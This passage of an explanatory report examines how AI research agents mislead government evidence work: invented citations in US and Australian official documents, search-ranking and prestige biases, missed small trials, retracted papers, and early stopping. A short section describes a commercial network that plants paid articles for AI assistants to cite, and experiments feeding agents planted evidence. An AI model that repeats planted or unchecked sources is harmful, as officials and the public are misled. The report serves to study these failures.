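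### Hennepin County v. HHS

The American case reached a federal court. Since 2010, Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, run by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). By law, three-quarters of the grant money, called Tier 1, pays for replicating programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". The rest, Tier 2, pays for developing and testing new approaches.

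On 23 June 2026, HHS invited applications for both tiers and required grant holders to teach abstinence and "body literacy", its term for knowing how a healthy body works. Three days later it cancelled 53 of the 67 existing grants, according to Healthy Teen Network's *Urgent Call to Action* (2026). Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex-education organisation sued on 14 July.

In its Tier 1 notice, *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026), HHS asserted that studies had found girls with body literacy education "much more likely to remain abstinent" than their peers. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, looked for the seven articles cited in the two notices and reported in a sworn declaration that two appeared to be "completely made up". Three others had not appeared in the journals named, although articles with similar titles had appeared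 elsewhere. Nobody challenged the remaining two, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

HHS cited "Sex Partner Concurrency: Measurement, Prevalence, and Correlates Among Adolescents", dated 2011, to support a statement that body literacy education leads adolescents to healthier decisions. The same four authors published an article with almost that title in a different journal in 2002, but its subjects were city-dwellers aged 18 to 39. The wrong title made a study of adults appear to be about adolescents, the group HHS was writing about.

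An editor could have spotted another mismatch without looking up the citation. HHS cited a review of fertility-awareness methods for its claim about abstinence, but the department's own footnote describes the review as covering reproductive health knowledge and self-efficacy (people's confidence in their ability to act). In their brief of 15 July, posted by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), the plaintiffs argued that the real articles with similar titles did not support the department's claims either.

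Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on 19 August. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) addresses the false references in one sentence, followed by a quotation from Talmor's declaration. Cooper wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cited studies that seemed not to exist or not to support the claims attached to them, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The count of five bad references out of seven is Talmor's, although HealthDay attributes it to the judge.

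Cooper granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. It stopped HHS from carrying out the new policy, including through the two notices. He declined to restore the cancelled grants because it was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims had the power to do so. The dispute continued into September, when the parties argued over a motion to hold the programme's funds, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings (2026).

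The injunction rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires federal agencies to act reasonably and explain their decisions. Cooper found that the policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious" under that law. He found that HHS had not defined terms applicants had to comply with, such as "gender ideology", and had offered no evidence for requiring every grant holder to teach abstinence. He also found that it had departed from its earlier policy without acknowledging the change. The false references were one detail in his discussion of the evidence. He did not decide whether the policy also violated free speech or the statute that funds the programme, and he described his conclusions as tentative.

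The plaintiffs told the court about the false references 22 days after HHS published them, and the injunction followed 35 days later. HHS had planned to award up to $63.4 million in Tier 1 grants on 30 September. The organisations harmed most were those whose existing grants HHS had cancelled, citing its priorities and its objections to the course materials. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland announced ten layoffs, and King County expected to lose most of the value of three years of research.

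HHS seems to have chosen the policy first and added the studies later as justification. It had mentioned body literacy in guidance issued in July 2025, which another judge struck down that October. At the hearing in August 2026, the government's lawyer attributed the shift to "the incoming administration".

Crosscheck argues that the false references appeared exactly where the law demanded evidence and none existed. That fits Tier 1, where the statute requires proof that a programme works. But genuine studies of body literacy would probably not have saved the Tier 1 requirement. A grant holder can replicate only a programme that someone has already run, and according to uncontested testimony, no pregnancy-prevention curriculum both centred on body literacy and met the other new conditions. Cooper would very likely have reached the same result if HHS had cited nothing.

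His opinion also contains a small paraphrasing error, which shows that careful human writers make them too. In the introduction, Cooper describes HHS as acknowledging "a near-absence of evidence" for body literacy. HHS wrote "near absence of body literacy education standards", which concerns what schools teach, and on the next page of the notice it presented studies as proof that the approach worked. Cooper quotes the phrase correctly later in the opinion.

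### The MAHA report and a consultancy's refund

HHS had faced similar criticism a year earlier. In May 2025, the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, chaired by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published an assessment of chronic disease in children. A week later the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of its more than 500 sources appeared not to exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told NOTUS that she had not written a paper on adolescent anxiety that the commission attributed to her. The White House blamed "formatting issues". Officials replaced the references, and HHS maintained that the substance of the assessment was unchanged.

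Governments can also get false references in reports they buy from consultants. In 2025, Deloitte reviewed the computer system that Australia uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague but outside her field. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment, which was a serious fault because the report assessed whether the system complied with the law. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department that commissioned the report kept its recommendations.

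| Document | Who exposed the references | Time from publication to exposure | What happened to the policy or conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| South African draft AI policy | Journalists | 15 days | Minister withdrew the draft |
| HHS grant notices | Opposing lawyer | 22 days | Court blocked the policy, mostly for other reasons |
| MAHA assessment | Journalists | 7 days | Unchanged |
| Deloitte report | Academic | Several weeks | Unchanged |

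In all four cases, an outsider found the false references after publication. Officials kept their conclusions in two of the cases, and they may be right that the false sources had no influence. If so, the references never served as evidence. But the conclusions may also have rested partly on those sources, and someone may then have looked for replacements that supported the same conclusions. An investigator would need drafts and search records to tell which happened, and governments rarely publish these.

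### How strong the evidence of AI use is

The evidence of AI use is clearest in the Deloitte case, because Deloitte disclosed in the corrected report that its team had used a set of tools based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In the MAHA assessment, *The Washington Post* found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software adds. The marker suggests that an OpenAI product was used at some point, but it does not show which one, or whether it wrote the text or only formatted the sources.

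In South Africa and in the grant notices, people inferred AI use from the errors. Malatsi called AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". Cooper was also judging from a pattern when he used the word "hallmark", and the passage of his opinion on the references describes no testimony about how HHS wrote the notices. The inference is reasonable, because real authors, nearly correct titles and the wrong journals are typical of references made up by a language model. But people also garble references, copy them from one another without reading them, and occasionally make them up.

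No public record of these four cases shows that anyone used a research agent, even where AI use is certain. The errors could have come from an ordinary chatbot answering without a search, which is arguably the better explanation because models with search invent fewer sources. The cases are therefore good evidence that false references can get through official review, but weak evidence about how reliable agents are when they plan searches and read sources.

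### Why the known cases are unrepresentative

Invented references dominate the public record partly because they are easy to expose. A reporter with no knowledge of the subject can search for a title, ask the journal whether it published the article, and write to the supposed author. Once they confirm that the article doesn't exist, the official who cited it has no defence. It is harder to notice that an agent failed to find a study, because the document contains no reference to check, and an official accused of overstating a conclusion can reply that experts disagree.

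The effect on the public record can be large. If *N* documents contain a certain fault, and outsiders expose it with probability *d*, the expected number of known cases is

*K* = *N* × *d*.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 official documents contain invented references and 400 rest on a one-sided search. If outsiders expose 20% of the first group and 1% of the second, the public will learn of 20 cases of invented references and four of one-sided searching. Invented references will then look five times as common as one-sided searches, when they are really a quarter as common. Nobody knows how many documents have either fault or what share of them is exposed, so nobody can tell from a list of scandals which fault does more damage.

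The chance that someone will notice a false reference also depends on the document. Journalists had reason to read a national AI policy and a report from Kennedy's commission closely, and the plaintiffs in *Hennepin County* had grants at stake. An internal briefing for a minister, or a technical annex on a subject that few people follow, may never have a reader who is looking for errors. If officials use research agents mostly for documents like these, the known cases are not representative.

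A fall in scandals would be equally hard to interpret. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, newer models with search gave links that nearly always worked but often did not support the claims. If officials move from chatbots to tools like those, reporters will find fewer invented sources, even if the documents are no more accurate.

The plaintiffs in *Hennepin County* could identify evidence that HHS had left out because they worked in the field and already knew the literature. They submitted sworn statements about research on the failures of abstinence-only teaching, and about studies contradicting the idea that birth control carries a risk of later infertility. HHS did not rebut the statements, and Cooper gave the omitted evidence much more space than the false references. Nothing in his opinion connects the omissions to AI, and officials were leaving out inconvenient studies long before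 language models existed. Measuring how often research agents leave out such studies requires controlled tests, in which researchers know beforehand what an agent could have found.

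## How search ranking tilts the evidence

If an agent reads an unrepresentative part of the evidence, its report can mislead even when every statement in it is true and accurately cited. Search ranking bias is a systematic tilt in what the agent reads, caused by which sources a search tool returns first and which of them the agent opens.

Suppose that 20 studies have tested a workplace safety rule, that ten found fewer injuries and ten found no effect, and that an agent reads eight of them. If it misses studies at random, it will read four of each kind on average, and its errors will tend to cancel out over many reports. If it is three times as likely to open a study that found a benefit, it will read about six of those and two of the others, and its errors will favor finding a benefit every time.

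The difference can be written as a covariance. Give each study a score *Y*, here 1 for a benefit and 0 for no effect, and let *S* be 1 if the agent reads the study and 0 if it doesn't. Then

mean of studies read − mean of all studies = Cov(*S*, *Y*) / P(*S* = 1).

In the example, the tilt is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, so 75% of the studies the agent reads show a benefit when the true share is 50%. If the agent misses studies at random, the covariance is zero on average, however few it reads, so low recall does not tilt a report by itself. The tilt requires a link between what a study found and the agent's chance of reading it.

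### Where the tilt enters

Suppose an official asks an agent, "What are the benefits of lower urban speed limits?" The agent turns the question into search queries, and a query containing "benefits" matches pages that use the word, many of them written by advocates. The search tool then ranks these pages, usually giving a lot of weight to relevance and popularity, neither of which shows how well a study was conducted. The agent usually won't read a sound trial that ranks just below the cut-off.

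The agent's choice of which results to open tilts the evidence further. If a journal article is behind a paywall, the agent may have to settle for the abstract or a press release. The model's memory adds to the tilt, because the agent can search by name for famous papers that came up many times in training. These effects compound because what the agent reads early shapes its later queries. Reviewers who search a bibliographic database avoid much of this, because the database returns every matching record and the reviewers screen them all.

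### Reversing the order of the results

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of ranking effects on a research agent. The study replaced the web search of a public agent, Open Deep Research, with fixed sets of documents on 36 debatable claims. Each document had a score from −1 (against the claim) to 1 (for it). The search tool listed supporting documents first in half of the 216 runs and opposing documents first in the other half.

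After the agent had chosen two documents, their average score differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of runs, those two documents together pointed in a different direction (for, against or neutral) from the full set. Both runs in each pair started with the same query, but by the fourth round the queries differed in 63.9% of pairs, and the sequences of documents read differed in 75.0%.

The 0.58 figure is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because no real search engine sorts pages by which side they take. The effect also seems smaller for medical evidence. When two small open models searched the studies behind 200 medical review questions, reversing the ranking moved the average by 0.24 in the paper's main comparison and by only about 0.04 in another analysis of the same questions.

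In a further 4,800 runs, the team replaced the models' choice of documents with a random choice, and their decision about when to stop with a fixed ten rounds. When the team repeated a question, the effect of choosing documents correlated at about 0.68 between repeats, while the effect of stopping correlated at only 0.10. In these tests, the choice of documents therefore produced a real tilt, while early stopping behaved more like random omission.

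Xiao and colleagues also propose a statistical correction. It predicts the score of every available document, then adjusts the prediction using the documents the agent read, giving more weight to those the agent was unlikely to choose. The correction cut the shift from 0.58 to 0.07. However, a prediction that ignored what the agent read was almost as accurate, with an average error of 0.24 compared with 0.23. The correction also requires a complete list of the available documents, which nobody has for the open web.

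*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested how the order of search results affected ten models on a simpler task. The questions concerned fictional people and events, so the models could not answer from memory. The first page of results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was irrelevant. Putting the document supporting the wrong answer first made nine of the models adopt that answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. Too many responses from the tenth, Claude Fable 5, were missing to tell whether order affected it. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence in full, they detected an order effect in only one model.

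Opening the right document helped some models much more than others. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 never adopted the wrong answer in runs where it opened the right document, but adopted it in 43% of the runs where it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 runs and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them. The task was artificial, with documents of under 20 words and a limit of three tool calls. In the published example, the two documents simply contradict each other, so some models may have used their order to choose between them.

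List position seems to have little influence on strong models when they can see every option. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of where the search tool listed them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that most models showed low position bias in a list-choice experiment, and that people showed more.

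### Which trials the chatbots found

*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots' choices with those of Cochrane's reviewers. The researchers, from the US National Institutes of Health and the University of Illinois, tested the ordinary chat versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with web search. They adapted their questions from 20 Cochrane reviews published in mid-2026, after all three chatbots' training data ended.

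Each prompt opened by describing the user as a patient, a clinician or an evidence-synthesis researcher. The rest of the prompt was the same for all three roles and asked for individual primary studies, not reviews. The team ran every combination four times, which gave 720 responses. One author checked all the proposed matches against Cochrane's lists by hand.

On average, a response found 39.2% of the studies that Cochrane had included.

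| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of included studies | 63.1% | 37.0% | 17.3% |
| Studies cited per response | 15.8 | 12.3 | 3.9 |
| Share of cited studies that Cochrane included | 64.6% | 52.3% | 69.0% |
| Overlap between repeated responses (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Much of the gap between the products comes from how many studies they list. Gemini's short lists contained the highest share of included studies, but a list of four studies cannot cover a large review. About 3% of the citations had errors such as a wrong year, and only 23, all from Claude, matched no real publication.

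The user's stated role changed what the chatbots found. Recall was 36.1% for patients, 38.6% for clinicians and 42.8% for researchers, and 43 of the included studies were found only for researchers. The effect was small compared with the difference between products, but changing only the opening sentence was enough to produce it.

The chatbots repeatedly missed the same studies. The team put every question to them 36 times, so each included study had 36 chances to appear. If every response had found a random 17.3% of the studies, Gemini's average, the chance of a given study never appearing would have been 0.827<sup>36</sup>, or about one in a thousand. In fact, 114 of the 442 studies never appeared, about one in four. Some questions were harder than others, which explains part of the excess. But the chatbots also kept finding the same studies, and an official who reruns a prompt will mostly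 get the same selection.

The trials that the chatbots found at least once had a median of 195 participants, against 97 for those they never found. They were also newer and more often cited. To separate these influences, Liu and colleagues fitted a regression to the 330 studies with complete data, using publication year, sample size, citations per year and open access. Only sample size was a statistically significant predictor. With other things equal,

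odds of being found ∝ *N*<sup>0.588</sup>,

where *N* is the number of participants. Each doubling of *N* multiplies the odds by 2<sup>0.588</sup>, or 1.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.24 to 1.81. If a trial with 100 participants had an even chance, a similar trial with 400 would have a chance of about 69%.

The study cannot show why. Search engines may rank landmark trials higher, the web may contain more pages about them, or the models may treat size as a sign of quality. The recall figures may also overstate the chatbots' performance, because the chatbots could have read earlier versions of the reviews. Claude mentioned a Cochrane review in 27.5% of its responses, despite the instruction to avoid such reviews.

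Liu and colleagues did not test deep research modes, which run many more searches and might find more of the small trials. These modes might also just produce longer lists. *TaxoBench* (2026) reports a retest in which newer research agents raised recall mainly by listing more papers, at lower precision.

### Whether favouring large trials does harm

A preference for large trials can improve a report. Small trials often overstate effects, partly because those with disappointing results are less likely to be published. Suppose three trials with 1,000 participants each find that a treatment cuts infections by 10%, and ten trials with 100 participants each find a cut of 30%. A meta-analysis that weights trials by size gives 15%. An agent that reads only the large trials will report 10%, which is closer to the truth if the small trials were published because their results were striking.

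Small trials may be the only evidence on children, on people with a rare disease or on a new treatment that no company has paid to test at scale. Reviewers also detect publication bias partly by checking whether small trials report larger effects than big ones, which an agent cannot do if it never finds the small trials.

Reviewers who distrust small trials can exclude them openly by setting a minimum size in the protocol, whereas a chatbot favours larger trials without telling the reader. The Cochrane test did not compare the results of the trials that the chatbots found with the results of those they missed, so it is unknown whether a trial's results were related to its chance of being found. The preference for larger trials might tilt conclusions towards caution, towards enthusiasm or not at all, and the effect probably varies by topic.

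### Famous papers, prestige and paywalls

Models that work from memory favour well-known papers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to fill each gap with real works. The works the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the papers had originally cited.

The models also disagreed less with the works they cited. Human authors used 19% of their citation sentences to contrast a work with their own or to dispute it, compared with 11% to 17% for the models. This may be related to the models' preference for famous papers, because the works that people cited as a contrast were newer and had fewer citations (322 on average, against 583 for works cited in support). Such a preference can therefore reduce the amount of criticism in a report even if the system isn't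 biased towards agreement.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the genuine references that ten models produced. The median citation count of these references ranged from 359 to 1,132, depending on the model, in fields where the median paper has 50 to 100 citations. Between 77% and 92% of the references were open access, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature as a whole.

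Search may weaken the preferences for highly cited and open-access papers. In the Cochrane test by Liu and colleagues, the link between citation rate and retrieval fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for trial size, and open access made no clear difference. There seems to be no published test of how a research agent's conclusions change when it can read paywalled articles.

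Prestige can also sway a model after the search tool has returned its results. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, gave eight models 250 research questions, each with ten candidate papers, and asked for the best one. They then swapped the authors, journals and citation counts between high- and low-prestige papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed in about 39% of cases. Some of these changes could be chance variation between runs, but overall the changes favoured the more prestigious paper significantly more often than not. In a pilot with three small models, the publication venue had the most influence and the authors' institution had almost none.

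Telling the models to ignore prestige gave mixed results. A mild instruction made the three commercial models change their recommendations more often. Such instructions also reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much more than they reduced its influence on the choice, so an official cannot rely on an agent's stated reasons to rule out this bias. The models worked from a supplied list, so a research agent that opens full papers might behave differently.

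### The wording and language of the question

A slanted question can affect the search, the reading or both. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on reading alone by giving eight models fixed sets of trial abstracts. They asked each question in a positive and a negative form, such as whether a treatment is safe or dangerous. The two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they asked the positive form twice. The slant had a real but small effect, and ordinary variation between runs produced far more disagreement.

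A user's wrong guess can lower a model's accuracy much more when the model also has to search. Xiao and Yu added a wrong guess to some questions, in the form "I believe the answer is [name], but I'm not sure — can you check?" This lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5 percentage points, mainly because documents supporting the correct answer appeared in its search results 55.5 points less often. The model put the suggested name into its queries, and the keyword search returned pages containing that name. A search engine that matches meanings as well as words might reduce this effect.

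Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 made most of their errors after opening a document that contained the correct answer. The common advice to tell a model to look for evidence against the leading answer raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points but lowered MiniMax's by 10.5. There is less evidence on actual research agents, though *DeepTRACE* found that GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers to both wordings of the same debate question.

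The language of a source also affects how likely it is to be cited. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any other source, although five of the six regions tested involved languages other than English. For questions in Russian, English Wikipedia and *The Guardian* together supplied 5.4% of citations, while the most-cited Russian outlet supplied 2.2%. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of mental-health questions in several languages, also found that chatbots consistently favoured English-language sources. Questions in Spanish could bring up translated pages from US institutions, which may not suit Spanish-speaking readers elsewhere.

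The supply of good pages in each language explains some of this, but the models also prefer some languages over others. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) tested which document a model would cite in answering an English question, changing only the documents' language. Models cited the correct document less accurately when it was not in English, even if all the competing documents were in the same language. A ministry outside the English-speaking world could therefore receive a report based on foreign evidence even when relevant local studies exist. None of these three tests used research agents.

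### Retracted papers

Journals retract papers for serious errors or misconduct, but the papers stay online, and old citations can keep them prominent in search results. From a random sample of 400 retracted papers, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that 53% were cited a year or more after retraction. The study also looked for 38,422 retracted works in a collection of scientific papers used to train language models. About a third were there, and for 79% of those, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

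Models are poor at recognising retracted papers from memory. According to *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models described high-profile retracted articles as not retracted at least 82% of the time.

Search does not reliably stop AI tools from citing retracted papers without a warning. Between June and September 2025, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues asked nine free AI tools about the topics of 15 retracted papers (*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, 2026). Each tool's overviews included between two and eight of the papers without a warning. The three tools designed for research did no better than the general chatbots, and none of them handled all five of the team's questions correctly for any paper.

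MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) tested four research tools on 21 retracted papers. Elicit used five of them, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, all without noting the retractions. After Consensus added retraction data to its search engine, its count fell to five. Much of the problem therefore comes from the search index and is fairly easy to fix.

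An AI system that rarely relies on retracted papers may be failing to find them rather than screening them out. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three models questions based on 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted work, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. But ChatGPT was also the best of the three at identifying the specific article behind a question.

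The only test of deep research modes covered just two retracted papers, one notorious and one obscure. The librarian Aaron Tay describes it in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*. OpenAI's and Google's agents flagged both papers because they searched the open web and found discussion of the retractions, while several academic tools summarised one or both without a warning.

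All these researchers chose questions that would lead to retracted papers, so their rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score equal to 1 minus the share of supporting citations that go to retracted work without a warning. A system citing broadly from the medical literature might score about 0.998 simply because retractions are rare. The danger is greater on contested questions, where retracted papers are concentrated.

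### Text written by AI and for AI

Search tools may favour text written by language models. Many of them use a neural retriever, a model that scores how well each passage matches a query. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reviews experiments in which retrievers ranked AI-written passages above human ones with similar meaning, and argues that retrievers can learn this bias from their training data. There seems to be no published measurement of whether the bias affects a research agent's report.

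Some of the sources that AI products cite are themselves AI-written. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and ran the cited pages through a detector. It classed about 16% of them as AI-generated, with the highest share for the environment. It is unclear whether the products favoured such text or merely reflected the web, because its share among all relevant pages is unknown. AI-written pages can be accurate, but if several repeat one original source, they may look like independent confirmation in a synthesis.

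Publishers have begun to write pages so that AI search will cite them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Jinadu and colleagues summarise two conflicting studies of it. Aggarwal and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding statistics and quotations, among other changes, raised a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. Puerto and colleagues found in 2025 that most such methods did little, and that the gains cancelled out as more publishers adopted them. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, stresses that a page's visibility depends on the engine, the date, the location and the wording of the question, so both results could be right for the systems tested.

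Honest optimisation and deliberate manipulation both change the text that an AI system reads. A health agency that rewrites its guidance more clearly and a company that plants favourable articles are both trying to influence what the system retrieves and repeats. *GEOHunter* (2026) documents a commercial network in China whose coordinated accounts publish paid articles on platforms that AI assistants search. All nine assistants in the study cited the network's articles.

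That network promoted ordinary consumer products. Companies facing regulation have at least as strong a reason to influence what an official's agent reads, but no one seems to have publicly measured how often they try or succeed. Experiments on research agents have started. Xiao and Yu describe one in which Pan and colleagues (2026) kept an agent's research plan fixed and varied how much planted evidence it encountered.

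## Missing studies and shallow reading

A research agent may miss a relevant study, or it may cite a study after reading only the abstract, a search snippet or someone else's summary.

### A rare harm reported in three studies

Suppose that 20 studies have tested a new sedative, that three of them report a rare but serious heart problem, and that an agent finds eight of the 20 at random. The chance that it misses all three is

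C(17, 8) / C(20, 8) = (12 × 11 × 10) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.19,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* studies from *n*. About one report in five would therefore be silent on the heart problem while accurately citing eight real studies. The risk depends heavily on recall. An agent that finds five of the studies misses the harm 40% of the time, and one that finds ten misses it 11% of the time.

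Random omission is the mild case. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, stopping early worked roughly like that, but the agents' choice of documents did not. Suppose that at each pick the agent is only a third as likely to choose a given harm study as any other given study. The three harm studies together then carry the weight of one ordinary study, and the chance of missing them all becomes

17/18 × 16/17 × … × 10/11 = 10/18 ≈ 0.56.

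A penalty of that size is plausible, since the regression by Liu and colleagues implies roughly that reduction in the odds for a trial with a sixth as many participants. Uneven selection can also help the official. If the prompt asks about harms, and this makes each harm study three times as likely to be picked as any other study, the chance of missing all three harm studies falls below 2%.

Shallow reading adds to the risk. Go back to the random search, and suppose that the agent reads only abstracts and that half of the abstracts of the harm studies mention the heart problem. The agent finds none, one, two or three of the harm studies with probabilities 0.193, 0.463, 0.295 and 0.049, so the chance that it never reads about the harm is

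0.193 + 0.463/2 + 0.295/4 + 0.049/8 ≈ 0.50.

### Why agents stop early

A search fixed in advance can give reviewers a long list of records to screen. For one of the Cochrane reviews examined in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025), the team screened 6,308 records and included 41 publications.

An agent has no such list, and several things push it to stop. Whatever it reads takes up space in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Each search also costs money and takes time, so engineers cap the number of searches or steps. The model often stops too soon even before it reaches those caps. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test, SeekBench, in which search agents answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. It also cites work suggesting that models may rely on superficial cues,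 such as how many turns they have taken, instead of checking whether they have found a decisive fact.

*DeepSearchQA* (2026) describes judging when a search is complete as perhaps the most critical ability that agents need to develop. This is hard for anyone to judge, because if the last five searches found nothing new, the evidence may be exhausted or the queries may have been too similar.

*Don't Stop Early* (2026) describes a system that sets a sufficiency condition before each research step and searches until it meets that condition. This brings an agent closer to following a protocol, but the condition must be well chosen. An agent told to find "at least five trials" of the sedative could do so without opening any of the three that matter.

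A language model can also write the whole search strategy in advance, as a librarian would. Nasser, El-Hajj Fuleihan and colleagues (2026), in *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies*, compared ways of doing this on published medical reviews. Directly asking GPT-4o for a search recovered 10% of the included studies on average. Taking a smaller model through the librarian's steps one at a time raised the average to 87%. Of those 81 searches, 62 recovered every included study and three recovered none. The test somewhat favored the method, because the team derived each research question from the title and abstract of the finished review and left out reviews whose searches returned more than 1,000 records.

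Even a careful fixed search has gaps. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of AI research, refined its search of two databases until it returned 126,244 records, but the search still missed about one in seven of the papers already known to be relevant. Many of the missing papers did not use the field's standard terms. Documenting a search makes it possible to measure such gaps.

### Studies found and then left out

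An AI research agent can find a study and still leave it out of its report. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tracked studies from the first search to the final evidence list. About 50 annotators screened more than 34,000 articles from Nature Portfolio journals and kept 422 meta-analyses whose lists of included studies they could recover in full. The researchers built a collection of 140,585 PubMed articles containing both the included studies and similar ones that the original reviewers had not selected. Each AI system received a research question specifying the population, intervention or exposure, comparison and outcomes, and had to write a report naming the studies it included.

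The main results cover 86 questions that the team held back for testing. Comparing three of the systems, all running on GPT-5.4, shows where the studies were lost. The first put 200 search results into a single prompt. The second, ProtoMA, which the team designed, screened articles one by one as reviewers do. The third, GPT-Researcher, is a public research agent.

| Share of the reviewers' studies (%) | Never retrieved | Retrieved but left out | In the final list |
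|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 8.3 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| ProtoMA | 20.7 | 40.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-Researcher | 27.7 | 42.0 | 30.3 |

All three lost more studies after the search than during it. The best system of any kind, a single prompt to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, listed 51.2% of the studies. Open Deep Research, a second research agent, listed 27.2%. If 20 studies existed and an agent listed a random 27% of them, it would miss the sedative's heart problem about 40% of the time.

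The agents' searches were also repetitive. On a sample of 12 questions, GPT-Researcher made 13 searches per question and got back 260 results, containing only 48 different articles. Giving the model more to read at once had limited value. When Xie and colleagues raised the number of articles in the single prompt from 5 to 200, token use rose almost fourteenfold, while the share of studies in the final list roughly doubled, from 17.5% to 36.5%. The share was about four percentage points higher at 100 articles than at 200, although a sample of 12 is too small to draw much from that difference.

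In one test that removed the need to search, the team gave GPT-5.4 only the studies that the human reviewers had included, and it still listed just 48.0% of them. Poor judgement may explain this, but the model had only titles, years and abstracts, and an abstract often does not show whether a study meets the inclusion rules. ProtoMA's screening step used even less information, because it cut each abstract to 500 characters, or about 80 words. Shallow reading can therefore cause an agent to drop a study that it has already found.

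These figures probably overstate the systems' performance, because every study that counted was in the collection. The team could match only about two-thirds of the test reviews' studies to PubMed, and it built the collection around those matches. On the other hand, the systems were scored as if the reviewers' list were correct, and some of the omissions may have been defensible.

Lau and Golder found the opposite pattern with Elicit, a commercial review tool, in early 2025. The four published reviews they used had included 195 publications. Elicit included 70 of these, found but excluded 34, and never found the other 91. It screens only the 500 results it ranks highest, and 76 of the 91 were in Semantic Scholar, the index it searches, so ranking caused most of the loss. One publication that met every inclusion criterion was excluded at screening because it scored 4.8 and inclusion required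 a score above 4.8.

The two results are compatible. The single prompt in *MetaSyn* relied on a search model trained for the task and a fairly small collection, whereas Elicit ranked over 126 million papers. With a wide search, more studies fail to reach the screening step. But Elicit also found 11 eligible publications that the human searches had missed, several of them outside the main medical databases, so Elicit and the reviewers missed partly different studies.

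The closest measurement for AI research is *TaxoBench*, which gave seven research agents the topics of 72 well-cited surveys on language models. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the papers the surveys' expert authors had cited, and the worst found 3.2%. Three newer agents found at most 25.1%. Survey authors choose citations partly by taste, so a missing paper is not always a gap in the evidence, but when an agent finds only a fifth of the experts' papers, its review rests on different evidence from theirs.

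### When the full text is out of reach

In *AUTOSYNTHESIS*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) built a system that carries out a whole meta-analysis, and tested it on whether messages written by language models persuade people more than messages written by humans. They compared its evidence with a published meta-analysis of seven studies. The system found 28 records, classified 19 as eligible and extracted usable numbers from eight. Five of those eight were among the seven in the published analysis, for a recall of 71.4% and a precision of 62.5%.

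The team then looked at each disagreement. Of the two studies missing from the system's analysis, the search had missed one, and the system could not obtain the PDF of the other. Of the three extra studies, one had appeared after the human reviewers' search and one was a preprint on a site they had not searched, so the team counted both as relevant. The third remained an error because it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them. After these corrections, recall rose to six of seven and precision to seven of eight.

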